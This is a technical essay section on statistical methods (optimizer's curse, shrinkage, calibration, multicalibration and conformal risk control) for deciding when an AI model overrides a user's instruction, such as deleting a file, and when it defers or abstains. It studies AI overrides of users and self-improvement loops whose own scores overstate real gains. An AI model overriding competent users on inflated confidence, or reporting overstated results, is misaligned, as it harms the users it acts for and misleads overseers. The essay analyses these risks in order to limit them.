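A model's estimates of its plans will often share errors. Smith and Winkler show that shared errors weaken the optimizer's curse when people choose among options, since an error that raises every estimate equally gives no option an advantage. Shared errors offer less protection against a bad override. If an agent wrongly believes that a folder is full of rubbish, it will overestimate the value of every plan for clearing the folder, while its estimate for leaving the folder alone stays the same.

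Developers use a similar procedure called *best-of-N*, in which a model writes N answers and a scoring program selects one. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines when the true quality of the selected answer starts to fall as N grows. It notes that rescaling the scores without changing their order does not affect when this happens. Shrinking every plan's estimate by the same rule therefore cannot lead an agent to a better plan, but can only help it decide whether the best-looking plan is worth carrying out.

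An agent can produce the same effect with a single plan by reconsidering it until it looks good enough. Suppose deleting a file has a true value of −1 and the agent's estimates have an error variance of 1. A single estimate will exceed a threshold of 1 about 2.3% of the time, but an agent that makes a new, independent estimate at each of 20 steps and acts as soon as one exceeds the threshold will delete the file 37% of the time. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for product tests at Meta. Shrinkage with the right prior is enough when each test concerns a different change, but the estimate needs a further correction when a company tests one change repeatedly and counts only the tests it passed. The agent could avoid the problem by averaging all its estimates instead of acting on the latest one.

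### Models that rewrite their own instructions

The closest measured case is Hu and Tang's *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026). They had language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type or answering school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 separate questions, which gave a much better estimate of the true change in performance.

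The current instruction plays the same role here as the user's choice, because most attempts to improve it make things worse. The first rewrite often helped, since the models started from a single sentence, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task.

In Hu and Tang's preregistered main study, the final version's score on the small set was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256. The gap was most misleading when there was little left to gain. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, started with an already good instruction and used 16 questions to choose among rewrites of it. The reported gains were 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on the other, but accuracy on the separate questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

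The theory predicted the average size of the error well. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, and the actual overstatement was 9.1. Predictions for individual tasks were off by up to about 6 points, but each was based on only four to six changes.

These loops differ from overrides because the estimates came from test scores rather than a model's own judgment, and no user was involved. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. Still, the study shows that the curse can be large in a system that uses language models, and that recorded results can improve steadily without real progress.

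### Shrinkage, a fresh estimate or a higher threshold

The three main remedies can be compared in the invented example.

| Rule for overriding | Overrides per 1,000 cases | Average true gain | Total true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate above 0 | 240 | −0.08 | −20 |
| Estimate above 1 (same as shrinkage) | 79 | 0.32 | +25 |
| Estimate above 2 | 17 | 0.75 | +13 |
| Two independent estimates, both above 0 | 113 | 0.33 | +37 |

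A higher threshold improves the average override, but beyond a certain point the assistant gives up more good overrides than bad ones. Raising the threshold also makes the raw estimates less believable. They exceed the true gain by an average of 0.92 at a threshold of 0 and 1.32 at a threshold of 1. A developer who raises the threshold should therefore not take the assistant's estimates at face value.

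Shrinkage sets the threshold from the evidence, but someone has to decide how strongly to shrink extreme estimates. With a prior centred on zero and both variances equal to 1, ordinary shrinkage reduces an estimate of 10 to 5. Mudd and colleagues' method, designed to preserve the strongest signals, reduces it only to about 9.6. That makes sense if very large benefits do occur, but it would be a poor choice for an assistant whose most confident answers include outdated ones.

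The second estimate does best in the table because it adds information, but it has to be independent. If it repeats the errors of the first estimate, the last row of the table becomes the same as the first row. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how easily this can happen in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment method could raise employment above the level achieved by random assignment. A standard evaluation method still estimated gains of about 60%. They also proved that such false gains can arise even when the predictive models are accurate and calibrated and a second model, trained on separate data, does the evaluation. Both models can be wrong in the same direction about cases unlike those in their data, and the optimisation tends to select those cases.

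A second copy of the same assistant is therefore a doubtful check. Even different models can share errors, as the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' programming study did. Running a test or asking the user is more likely to give independent evidence.

Hu and Tang compared two ways to report a loop's gain, shrinkage and a fresh estimate. These are the errors for loops that used 16 questions, in which the true gain averaged 6.2 percentage points.

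| Estimate of the gain | Average error | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Loop's own scores | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Loop's own scores after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Fresh test with 64 new questions | 0.0 | 5.7 |

Shrinkage removed nearly all of the average error but overcorrected on some tasks and undercorrected on others. The fresh test needed about a tenth as many evaluations as the loop, but its typical error was almost as large as the average gain.

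Better estimates did not lead to better decisions over a whole run. Hu and Tang tried a shrinkage rule, a rule that required a new version to win on both halves of the question set, and a strict significance test. None did better than simply keeping whichever version scored highest. On one task, the significance test accepted two changes in eight runs, neither harmful, and accuracy rose by 6.3 points. The simple rule accepted 22 changes, four of them harmful, and accuracy rose by 13.7 points. The shrinkage rule was significantly worse on the mathematics problems, where its prior came from a single earlier run.

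This result may not carry over to overrides. When a loop keeps an instruction partly through luck, that instruction has an inflated score. Later versions must beat this score, which Hu and Tang suggest may act as a hidden threshold. A user's instruction has no inflated score that an override must beat. A loop can also replace a harmful rewrite in a later round, whereas an assistant may be unable to recover a deleted file, so accepting four harmful changes to get 18 good ones would often not be worthwhile for an assistant.

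The best correction also depends on what the estimate is for. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) simulated experiments that compared several treatments. Uncorrected estimates were best for choosing a treatment, while corrected ones were often better for predicting how well it would work. Corrections can also add noise to an estimate, making it harder to tell whether a new treatment beats one that already works well. An assistant has the same difficulty when it considers overriding a competent user.

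There is little direct evidence about how much the curse affects assistants' overrides. *XYEval* (2026) records whether agents disagree or comply with users, but its test cases involve users who give misleading advice, so it cannot show how often agents override users who are right. Measuring the curse would require an assistant's estimate of the benefit before each override and a reliable judgment of the outcome afterwards, and nobody appears to have published such a record.

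The curse also occurs only if the assistant's estimates influence what it does. The models that Wang and colleagues tested largely ignored their own estimates. When an assistant does this, its overrides may still go badly, but not because they were selected using those estimates.

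## Average calibration and telling good overrides from bad

Perfectly calibrated confidence may not help an assistant choose which disputes to concede. Suppose two models each disagree with their users on 100 yes/no questions and are right in 70 of them. Model A's stated confidence is 70% every time. Model B's is 90% in 60 cases, of which it gets 54 right, and 40% in the other 40, of which it gets 16 right. Both have a calibration error of zero. The table shows what happens if each overrides its user whenever its confidence is above 60%.

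| Model | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Total gain if L = 1.5G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | 30 | +25G |
| B | 60 | 54 | 6 | +45G |

A threshold of 60% is correct when a wrong override does 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. By deferring in 40 cases, B gives up 16 good overrides and avoids 24 bad ones. If a wrong override did four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold would be 80%. A would then always defer and gain nothing, while B would make the same 60 overrides and gain 30G.

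### Murphy's decomposition

Calibration error misses this difference, but the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, registers it. A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.15, where lower is better. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out a formula from Murphy (1973) that splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

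*Uncertainty* is the overall success rate times the overall failure rate, which here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that always states its average accuracy, as A does, gets this score.

*Reliability* measures miscalibration. It is the squared gap between confidence and success rate at each level of confidence, averaged over all cases. Despite the name, zero is the best value.

*Resolution* instead uses the gap between the success rate at each confidence level and the overall success rate. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) expresses it as a variance, since it measures how much the success rate varies with the stated confidence. B is right in 90% of 60 cases and 40% of the other 40, compared with 70% overall. Its resolution is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, which accounts for its whole advantage over A.

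A third model, C, sorts its cases exactly as B does but states 95% and 70% instead of 90% and 40%.

| Model | Stated confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% or 40% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C | 95% or 70% | 0.0375 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.1875 |

C is overconfident by 15 percentage points but still has a better Brier score than A, which is perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 60%, C would override every time and make 30 mistakes, just like A. But a developer who discovered that C is right only 40% of the time when it reports 70% confidence could correct the number and make C as useful as B. A similar correction wouldn't help A, because A has the same confidence in its good and bad overrides.

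A better Brier score does not show which part improved, so developers cannot credit the improvement to calibration alone, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out. Resolution also does not depend on direction, according to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026). A model that stated 0% for all its right answers and 100% for all its wrong ones would have the highest possible resolution. AUROC does depend on direction. It is 0.5 for A, 0.79 for B and C, and 0 for the model whose confidence is reversed.

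### Risk–coverage curves

The comparison between A and B used particular thresholds, but a *risk–coverage curve* shows how a model would do at every threshold. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases in which a system commits to an answer, and selective risk as its average loss in those cases. For overrides, coverage is the share of disputes in which the assistant overrides the user, and risk is the override error rate. Sorting the disputes by the assistant's confidence, highest first, and computing the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on gives the curve.

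| Share of disputes overridden | Error rate, A | Error rate, B or C | Error rate, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| 80% | 30% | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A's curve is flat because its confidence gives no reason to choose one dispute over another. B and C have the same curve because they rank the cases in the same order, and only the order affects the curve. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. The area is 0.30 for A, 0.15 for B and C, and 0.05 for a perfect ranking of the same answers.

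Training for calibration does not necessarily produce a good curve. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a small Qwen model on questions with incomplete or distracting evidence. They rewarded the first copy only for right answers. The second also lost points according to the squared error in its stated confidence. The higher the third copy's confidence in an answer ranked within the batch, the more it gained if the answer was right and the more it lost if the answer was wrong.

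| Training reward | Calibration error | Accuracy of the most confident 10% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 56 points | 45.5% | 0.56 |
| Right answers and accurate confidence | 5 points | 53.5% | 0.51 |
| Right answers ranked by confidence | 24 points | 66.0% | 0.44 |

The copy with by far the lowest calibration error had become rather like model A. Its confidence averaged 45% on questions that all three copies got right and 39% on questions that all three got wrong. For the copy trained on ranking, the averages were 89% and 52%. The second copy's small gap is a little surprising, because its penalty was the Brier score, which rewards resolution as well as calibration. In this experiment, training seems to have improved mainly the calibration.

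Luo and colleagues also tried to reach 75% accuracy on medical examination questions by having each copy answer only when its confidence was high enough. The ranking-trained copy answered 3.0% of the test questions and got 78.9% of those right. The calibration-trained copy answered 1.4% and got 72.2% right, missing the target. They answered only about 38 and 18 questions, respectively, so the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Either copy would have left nearly every question to a doctor.

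### Recalibration leaves the order unchanged

The usual kinds of recalibration cannot reorder a model's estimates, so they cannot change its AUROC or its risk–coverage curve. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, for example, Platt scaling did not change a coding agent's AUROC.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages to measure how often they would need to defer to people. For each African language, Grimbly calculated the share of questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its error rate in English. The average share was 7.6%. Recalibration reduced the average calibration error in the African languages from 43 points to about 5 on questions not used to fit the correction, but the share the models could answer stayed at about 7.5%.

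A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised that share to 51%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each accounted for about half of the shortfall. Recalibration can't fix either problem, but it would show developers how rarely these models should answer without a person's help.

### Does stated confidence rank answers?

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether models' stated confidence is useful for ranking. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* found no useful signal in five of six leading models. The models read three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness?", matched them to a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45, and stated their confidence in each match. The table combines results from four versions of the prompt. A positive correlation means that a model was more confident when it was right.

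| Model | Average confidence | Standard deviation of confidence | Correlation with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 68% | 7 points | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 6 points | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 13 points | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 8 points | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 8 points | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 5 points | +0.02 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is close to a real example of model A. With the plainest prompt, its confidence averaged 64% and its accuracy was 63%, but across all four prompts its confidence had almost no relation to whether it was right. For the three models with clearly negative correlations, a higher confidence threshold would have selected slightly worse answers. DeepSeek V4's confidence hardly varied, so it could not have tracked accuracy closely even if the model could partly detect its own mistakes.

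These correlations are weak evidence about other tasks. The study used the same three texts in every session, and they were chosen because they were misleading. The boy's text was the most formal, and the oldest writer's was a casual one about hockey. A negative correlation may mean only that a model was most confident about the text it misread. The matches within a session also depend on each other, since a model that mislabels one text must mislabel another. The weaker correlations, those of Claude and Gemini, might not hold in an analysis that accounted for this dependence.

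*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* reached a more favourable conclusion. Its agents shopped in a simulated store, did household chores in a text simulation and carried out tasks on copies of real websites, rating their confidence from 0 to 1 at each step. The table gives the AUROC for how well GPT-5.1's final rating separated successful tasks from failed ones under three kinds of prompt.

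| Prompt | Shopping | Household chores | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rates its confidence | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Agent can also see its earlier ratings | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Agent also rates how unclear the request is | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

Most of these figures are high, though one is below chance. The agent was still badly overconfident, with calibration errors of 24 to 66 points across the study's five sets of tasks. In the shopping tasks with the simplest prompt, it had an AUROC of 0.86 but a calibration error of 48 points, so it resembles model C. The paper concludes that such scores are useful for ranking but need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities.

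Some of the study's other high scores had little to do with confidence. The geometric mean of the ratings from every step gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96 on household chores. When the researcher replaced the ratings with random numbers, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.94, and a score based only on the number of steps reached 0.96 to 0.99. Failed chores took more steps, and the geometric mean tends to fall as the number of steps grows, so even random ratings tended to give failed chores lower scores. A developer could easily mistake the high AUROCs for evidence that the assistant's confidence ratings predict failure.

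The two studies probably disagree partly because they collected ratings at different times. By its last step, an agent has seen most of what happened and may know that it never found the mug. A model matching texts to writers gets no feedback before it states its confidence. Most overrides are more like the second case, because the assistant has to decide before it sees the result. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the estimates coding agents made before starting work had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.64.

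AUROC also depends on the range of difficulty. A model can get a high AUROC by recognising that some questions are easy, even if it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones on the hard questions. Grimbly ranked the English questions by how often thousands of other models had got them wrong. The seven models' token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.82 on all the questions and 0.54 on the hardest tenth. The three texts about happiness hardly varied in difficulty, whereas the agents' tasks varied a good deal.

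This may also explain why stated confidence did better in ConfidenceBench, which mixed four very different kinds of question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often when it stated higher confidence. Some of that pattern could come from the model telling the kinds of question apart.

The questions on which an assistant and a competent user disagree probably resemble the hardest questions more than the full set. Both usually answer easy questions correctly, and so agree. A developer who measures AUROC on all of an assistant's answers may therefore overestimate how well its confidence will separate good overrides from bad ones.

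### Calibrated overall, overconfident in disputes

Calibration can also differ between disputes and other cases. In the earlier example, the assistant is right on 90% of yes/no questions and the user is right on 80%, with independent errors. If the assistant states 90% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated over 1,000 questions.

| Questions | Number | Assistant right | Success rate |
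|---|---|---|---|
| User agrees | 740 | 720 | 97% |
| User disagrees | 260 | 180 | 69% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The assistant is underconfident by 7 points when the user agrees and overconfident by 21 points when the user disagrees. The two errors cancel exactly in the overall average, but every override happens when the user disagrees.

Even an assistant that is calibrated across all its disputes may be overconfident with some users. Suppose it states 80% confidence in 1,000 disputes and is right in 800. If 800 of the disputes are with beginners and it is right in 720 of those, it is right in only 80 of the 200 with experts. If it overrides users whenever its confidence is above 60%, it overrides all of them, and it is wrong in 120 of the 200 cases where it overrides an expert.

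Averaging across subjects can hide errors in the same way. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about academic citations for mathematical theorems. The model could look perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence would be a worse guide to when to trust it for a mathematician than for a schoolchild.

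### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration* requires confidence to match the success rate within each of many groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to prevent a kind of discrimination. A lender could give every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. That number would be perfectly calibrated if it matched the community's average repayment rate, but members who were likely to repay would still lose out because the lender would underrate them, as model A underrates its good overrides.

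Applied to an assistant, the definition starts with a list of groups, such as medical questions, expert users and disputes. For every group and every level of confidence v, it requires that

|v − success rate among the group's cases at confidence v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The formal version allows exceptions for a small fraction of cases. Groups may overlap, so a dispute with an expert about medicine counts in all three.

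Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method starts with any set of estimates and looks for a group and confidence level where the estimates are too far from the group's actual success rate. It moves those estimates towards that rate, then searches again. Each correction brings the estimates closer to the true probabilities overall, so the process must end, and it loses almost no accuracy.

Unlike ordinary recalibration, this can change the ranking. In the example with experts and beginners, it would lower the assistant's confidence from 80% to 40% in disputes with experts and raise it to 90% in disputes with beginners. The assistant would then defer to the experts, which would prevent 120 wrong overrides but also 80 right ones.

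*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) found a similar split in real data, using estimates for Qwen3-8B's answers that were already calibrated within each subject. Among computer-security answers with estimates between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, a close match. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the rest.

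Grouping answers by subject and by features of the written reasoning, such as whether it expressed doubt or revised an earlier claim, reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions, compared with grouping by subject alone. This can work even if the reasoning does not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer, as long as the reasoning differs, on average, between answers whose estimates are too high and answers whose estimates are too low. The main experiments used one small model, so the best groups for a leading assistant may be different.

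### Why it cannot reach every case

A developer might try to protect every user by making the groups ever smaller, until each contains a single case. Fedorova and colleagues note that estimates calibrated for every single case would have to equal the true probability of each one. The developer could not learn those probabilities from any record, because each case has only one outcome, and a success is possible whether the chance of being right was 95% or 30%.

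The same problem affects small groups well before that point. Suppose a developer has 6,000 cases with known outcomes and sorts them by ten subjects, three levels of expertise, whether the user disagreed, and ten levels of confidence. That makes 600 combinations with an average of ten cases each. If the assistant is right in seven of the ten, the standard error is about 14 points, too large to tell whether 60% or 80% is the better estimate. If the developer instead treats subject, expertise and disagreement as separate, overlapping groupings, each level of confidence has an average of 60 cases per subject, 200 per level of expertise, and 300 each for users who disagreed and users who didn't. But the guarantee then covers experts and medical questions separately, and may fail for experts asking medical questions.

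Hébert-Johnson and colleagues calculated how many examples are enough for their method. The number rises only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a long list of groups adds relatively few examples. But by their formula, halving the size of the smallest group nearly triples the number, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45.

The groups must also depend on information that the assistant has before it acts. It can often know that a user disagrees, and perhaps that the user is a doctor. It cannot use "disputes in which the user is right" as a group, because it would have to know who is right to sort cases into that group. After multicalibration, an assistant that states 40% confidence in disputes with experts is still right in 80 of the 200, and it needs more evidence, such as a search result or the expert's reasons, to tell which 80.

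## Conformal prediction as a guarantee for abstaining

A developer can limit how often an assistant wrongly overrides its users, even if the assistant cannot tell which disputes with experts it is right about. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, does this by setting a confidence threshold using past cases with known outcomes. It works with any confidence score, however badly calibrated. The limit holds even with a few dozen past cases, as long as new cases resemble them.

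### The quantile rule

In its original form, conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose a developer has 199 past questions with known answers. For each question, the developer computes a score that is high when the model gave the right answer a low probability. A common choice is one minus that probability, so a right answer with a probability of 0.7 scores 0.3.

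For n past cases and a target error rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 199 cases and a 5% target, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190. If the 190th smallest score is 0.85, the model answers a new question with every option that scores at most 0.85, which means every option to which it assigns a probability of at least 15%.

If the new question is like the old ones, this set will contain the right answer at least 95% of the time. The score of the right answer, ranked with the other 199, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The set leaves out the right answer only if that rank is among the top ten, and the chance of that is 10 in 200, or 5%.

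This argument holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model has to keep more options to reach 95%. One that gave 25% to each of four options would keep all four every time, which satisfies the guarantee but doesn't help the user.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) uses these sets to decide when a robot should act. A language model considers several actions that might carry out an instruction, and conformal prediction discards the unlikely ones. The robot acts if only one action remains and asks a person for help if several do. Similarly, a coding agent told to delete "the old branch" could ask which one the user means when two branches fit that description.

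Conformal prediction guarantees how often the set contains the right action, which is weaker than guaranteeing how often the robot is right when it acts without asking. With a 5% target, the right action could be missing from 50 sets in 1,000. If the robot acts without asking on 400 of those 1,000 instructions, and the 400 include all 50 where the right action is missing, 12.5% of its actions on those 400 are wrong.

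### A threshold for overriding

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to other kinds of error. Their version starts with a *loss*, a number for how badly each case went, which must never increase as the threshold becomes stricter. For overrides, the loss can be 1 if the assistant overrides a user who was right, and 0 otherwise. The rule is to choose the lowest threshold at which

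(n ÷ (n + 1)) × average past loss + B ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss, here 1. The average past loss is the number of wrong overrides divided by n, so the rule becomes

(wrong overrides + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 199 past cases and a 5% target, the number of wrong overrides plus one can be at most 10. The developer works out what the assistant would have done in each past case at each threshold, and picks the lowest threshold with at most 9 wrong overrides. If the assistant overrides whenever its confidence is above the threshold, the chosen threshold is the confidence of its tenth most confident wrong answer.

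The extra 1 in the formula counts the new case as a wrong override, which is the worst outcome. If the developer knew how the new case would turn out, they could pick the lowest threshold that gives at most 10 wrong overrides among all 200 cases. The new case is equally likely to be any of the 200, so its chance of being one of those wrong overrides would be at most 5%. The threshold chosen from the 199 past cases is at least as high, because it counts the new case as a wrong override whether or not it is one. Raising the threshold can only prevent wrong overrides, so the chance stays at or below 5%.

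The rule is only slightly stricter than necessary. With 199 cases, the average rate of wrong overrides is also at least 4%, if the confidence scores have no ties and the assistant would exceed the target by always overriding. In a test on medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% target for the share of each polyp that a program missed. With 1,000 labelled images used to set the threshold, the average share missed was 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

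A stricter target requires more past cases. A 5% target requires at least 19, none of them a wrong override, and a 0.1% target requires at least 999. With fewer cases, no threshold satisfies the rule, so the assistant has to defer every time.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee is an average over both the past cases and the new one. A developer has only one set of past cases, which may be a lucky one. If the cases are independent, about one in ten sets of 199 cases will produce a threshold at which the true rate of wrong overrides is above 7%. A developer who wants to be 95% sure that the true rate is at most 5% can allow only 4 wrong overrides among the 199 cases instead of 9.

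### Five per cent of all requests

The 5% in this guarantee is a share of all requests, including those where the assistant defers. If the assistant overrides the user on only some requests, much more than 5% of those overrides can be wrong.

| Share of requests overridden | Overrides in 1,000 requests | Wrong overrides allowed | Largest override error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
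| 50% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

An assistant that guessed at random on yes/no questions and attached a random confidence to each guess could meet the 5% target. The rule would set the threshold so that the assistant overrides on about 10% of requests, and half of those overrides would be wrong.

If a wrong override does four times as much harm as a right one does good, an assistant that overrides on 10% of requests would need a target of wrong overrides on at most 2% of all requests to avoid doing more harm than good. But the developer learns how often the assistant overrides only after choosing the threshold, and changing the target at that point invalidates the guarantee.

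In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) applied risk control to a model that can answer or say "I don't know". Their loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. To measure confidence, they had Gemini Pro answer each question, then generate ten more answers and judge how many matched the first.

The model was tested on puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, using 3,200 past cases and a target of wrong answers on at most 10% of all questions. It answered 6.5% of new questions wrongly and abstained on 11%. With token probabilities as the confidence score, it answered 8.4% wrongly and abstained on 22%. Both results met the target, but with token probabilities the model answered only 78% of the questions, so 10.8% of the answers it gave were wrong.

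The guarantee also depends on correct labels for the past cases. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the model itself to judge whether long answers matched the correct ones. After checking 100 of its judgments by hand, they estimated that the true error rate could be up to 5 points higher than measured. Labels for overrides would be harder to get, because someone would have to establish whether the user was right or would have approved.

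An assistant can withdraw part of an answer and keep the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split GPT-4's answers into separate claims and removed the doubtful ones. They scored each claim by how often it reappeared in five other answers to the same question. For each past answer, they then found the lowest threshold that removed every false claim, and applied the quantile rule to those thresholds.

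The share of answers with no false claims rose from about 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for questions people had typed into Google, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems. The biographies lost about half their claims. In one, the model kept the name of a journalist's newspaper and the subjects he covered but dropped his date of birth. An assistant could similarly correct a user on one point and leave a doubtful one alone.

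An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so a system can satisfy this guarantee too by saying nothing. The tests were small, with 50 questions of each kind, half for setting the threshold and half for testing it. Partly because each test half was so small, the measured share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits of the questions.

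### Limiting errors among the overrides

A developer who wants to limit the override error rate itself cannot use the same rule, because a stricter threshold can raise this rate. Suppose an assistant makes ten overrides, one of them wrong. If a stricter threshold removes five of the correct ones, the error rate rises from 10% to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their rule can miss its target by almost any amount when a stricter threshold can increase the loss.

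Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, found a weaker guarantee for this case. The developer picks the lowest threshold at which the error rate among past overrides is at or below α. The error rate among new overrides is then at most

α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] ÷ (n + 1).

We find K by pooling the past cases with the new one, leaving out one case at a time, and choosing the threshold again each time. K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking, and E[K] is the average of K. With 199 past cases, a 20% target and an average K of 3, the limit is 22.4%.

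K tends to be small when confidence ranks right answers well above wrong ones. It can be large when the error rate stays near the target over a wide range of thresholds, because removing one case may move the threshold a long way. So this guarantee, unlike the one over all requests, is strong only if the assistant's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. K must also be estimated from the data.

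Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, instead calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate at each threshold, using the number of answers the model would have given and how many were wrong. They choose the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping this bound at or below the target. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

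The choice of bound matters a great deal. If 2 of 100 past answers were wrong, the 95% upper bound is 6.2% by the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. By Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but cruder, it is

0.02 + √(ln(1 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × 100)) = 0.142, or 14.2%.

Even with the exact method, a 5% limit requires at least 59 past overrides, all of them correct. An assistant that overrides on 10% of requests would need about 590 past requests to collect that many.

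Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models on common-sense and trivia questions. They randomly split each set of questions into past and new cases 100 times, and measured confidence by how much ten sampled answers agreed in meaning. The table shows results for five of the models on the common-sense questions, with a 5% target and the exact bound.

| Model | Error rate if it always answers | Trials with no valid threshold | Questions answered | Error rate among answers |
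|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 0 of 100 | 66% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 0 of 100 | 57% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 0 of 100 | 39% | 4.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 86 of 100 | 4% | 5.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | 100 of 100 | – | – |

The better models could answer most questions within the limit. Vicuna-13B slightly exceeded it in the 14 trials that produced a threshold, probably because those trials had unusually favourable past cases. The cruder bound never produced a threshold for six of the seven models on the trivia questions with a 5% target.

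The proof does not fully cover these experiments. When a developer checks many thresholds, one may pass by luck, so the proof requires a stricter bound for each. The published algorithm checks every observed score without the stricter bound and keeps the most permissive one that passes. The error rates suggest that this omission did little harm here, but a developer who needs the guarantee should use the stricter bound.

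Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, also aim to limit errors among the answers given. They argue that the error rate over all requests is less useful because anyone can see whether the model answered. They apply the quantile rule to the model's uncertainty, which fixes the share of questions it answers, and then estimate how many of those answers are right.

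Suppose a model got 120 of 199 past questions right, and its threshold lets it answer 100 of them, including 90 of the 120 it got right. The formula multiplies the share of right answers it keeps (90/121) by its overall accuracy (120/199), then divides by the largest share of questions it should answer (0.505). The result is 89%, just below the model's 90% accuracy on the past questions it answered. But the proof treats the model's past accuracy as its true accuracy, so with few past questions the result is closer to an estimate than a guarantee.

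Xu and colleagues also developed a confidence score based on changes in the model's activations between layers. With a small Gemma model, the score had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.86 on six sets of questions, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for a score based on token probabilities. On average, 75% of the answers the model gave were right. If an assistant were right that often when it overrode users, overriding would be justified only if a wrong override did less than three times as much harm as a right one did good.

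### When past cases stop resembling new ones

All these guarantees assume *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the past and new cases would not change their joint probability. Someone who received all 200 cases in a shuffled pile should therefore have no way to tell which was the new one. Cases drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable. So are names drawn from a hat without replacement, although each draw affects the next. Dong and Shinnou state their result for exchangeable cases, but their proof uses the stronger assumption of independence.

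Override decisions can break this assumption when users raise new topics, since a threshold set on programming disputes may be unreliable for tax disputes. They can also break it when the answer to a question has changed since training, because the question may look just like one whose answer has not.

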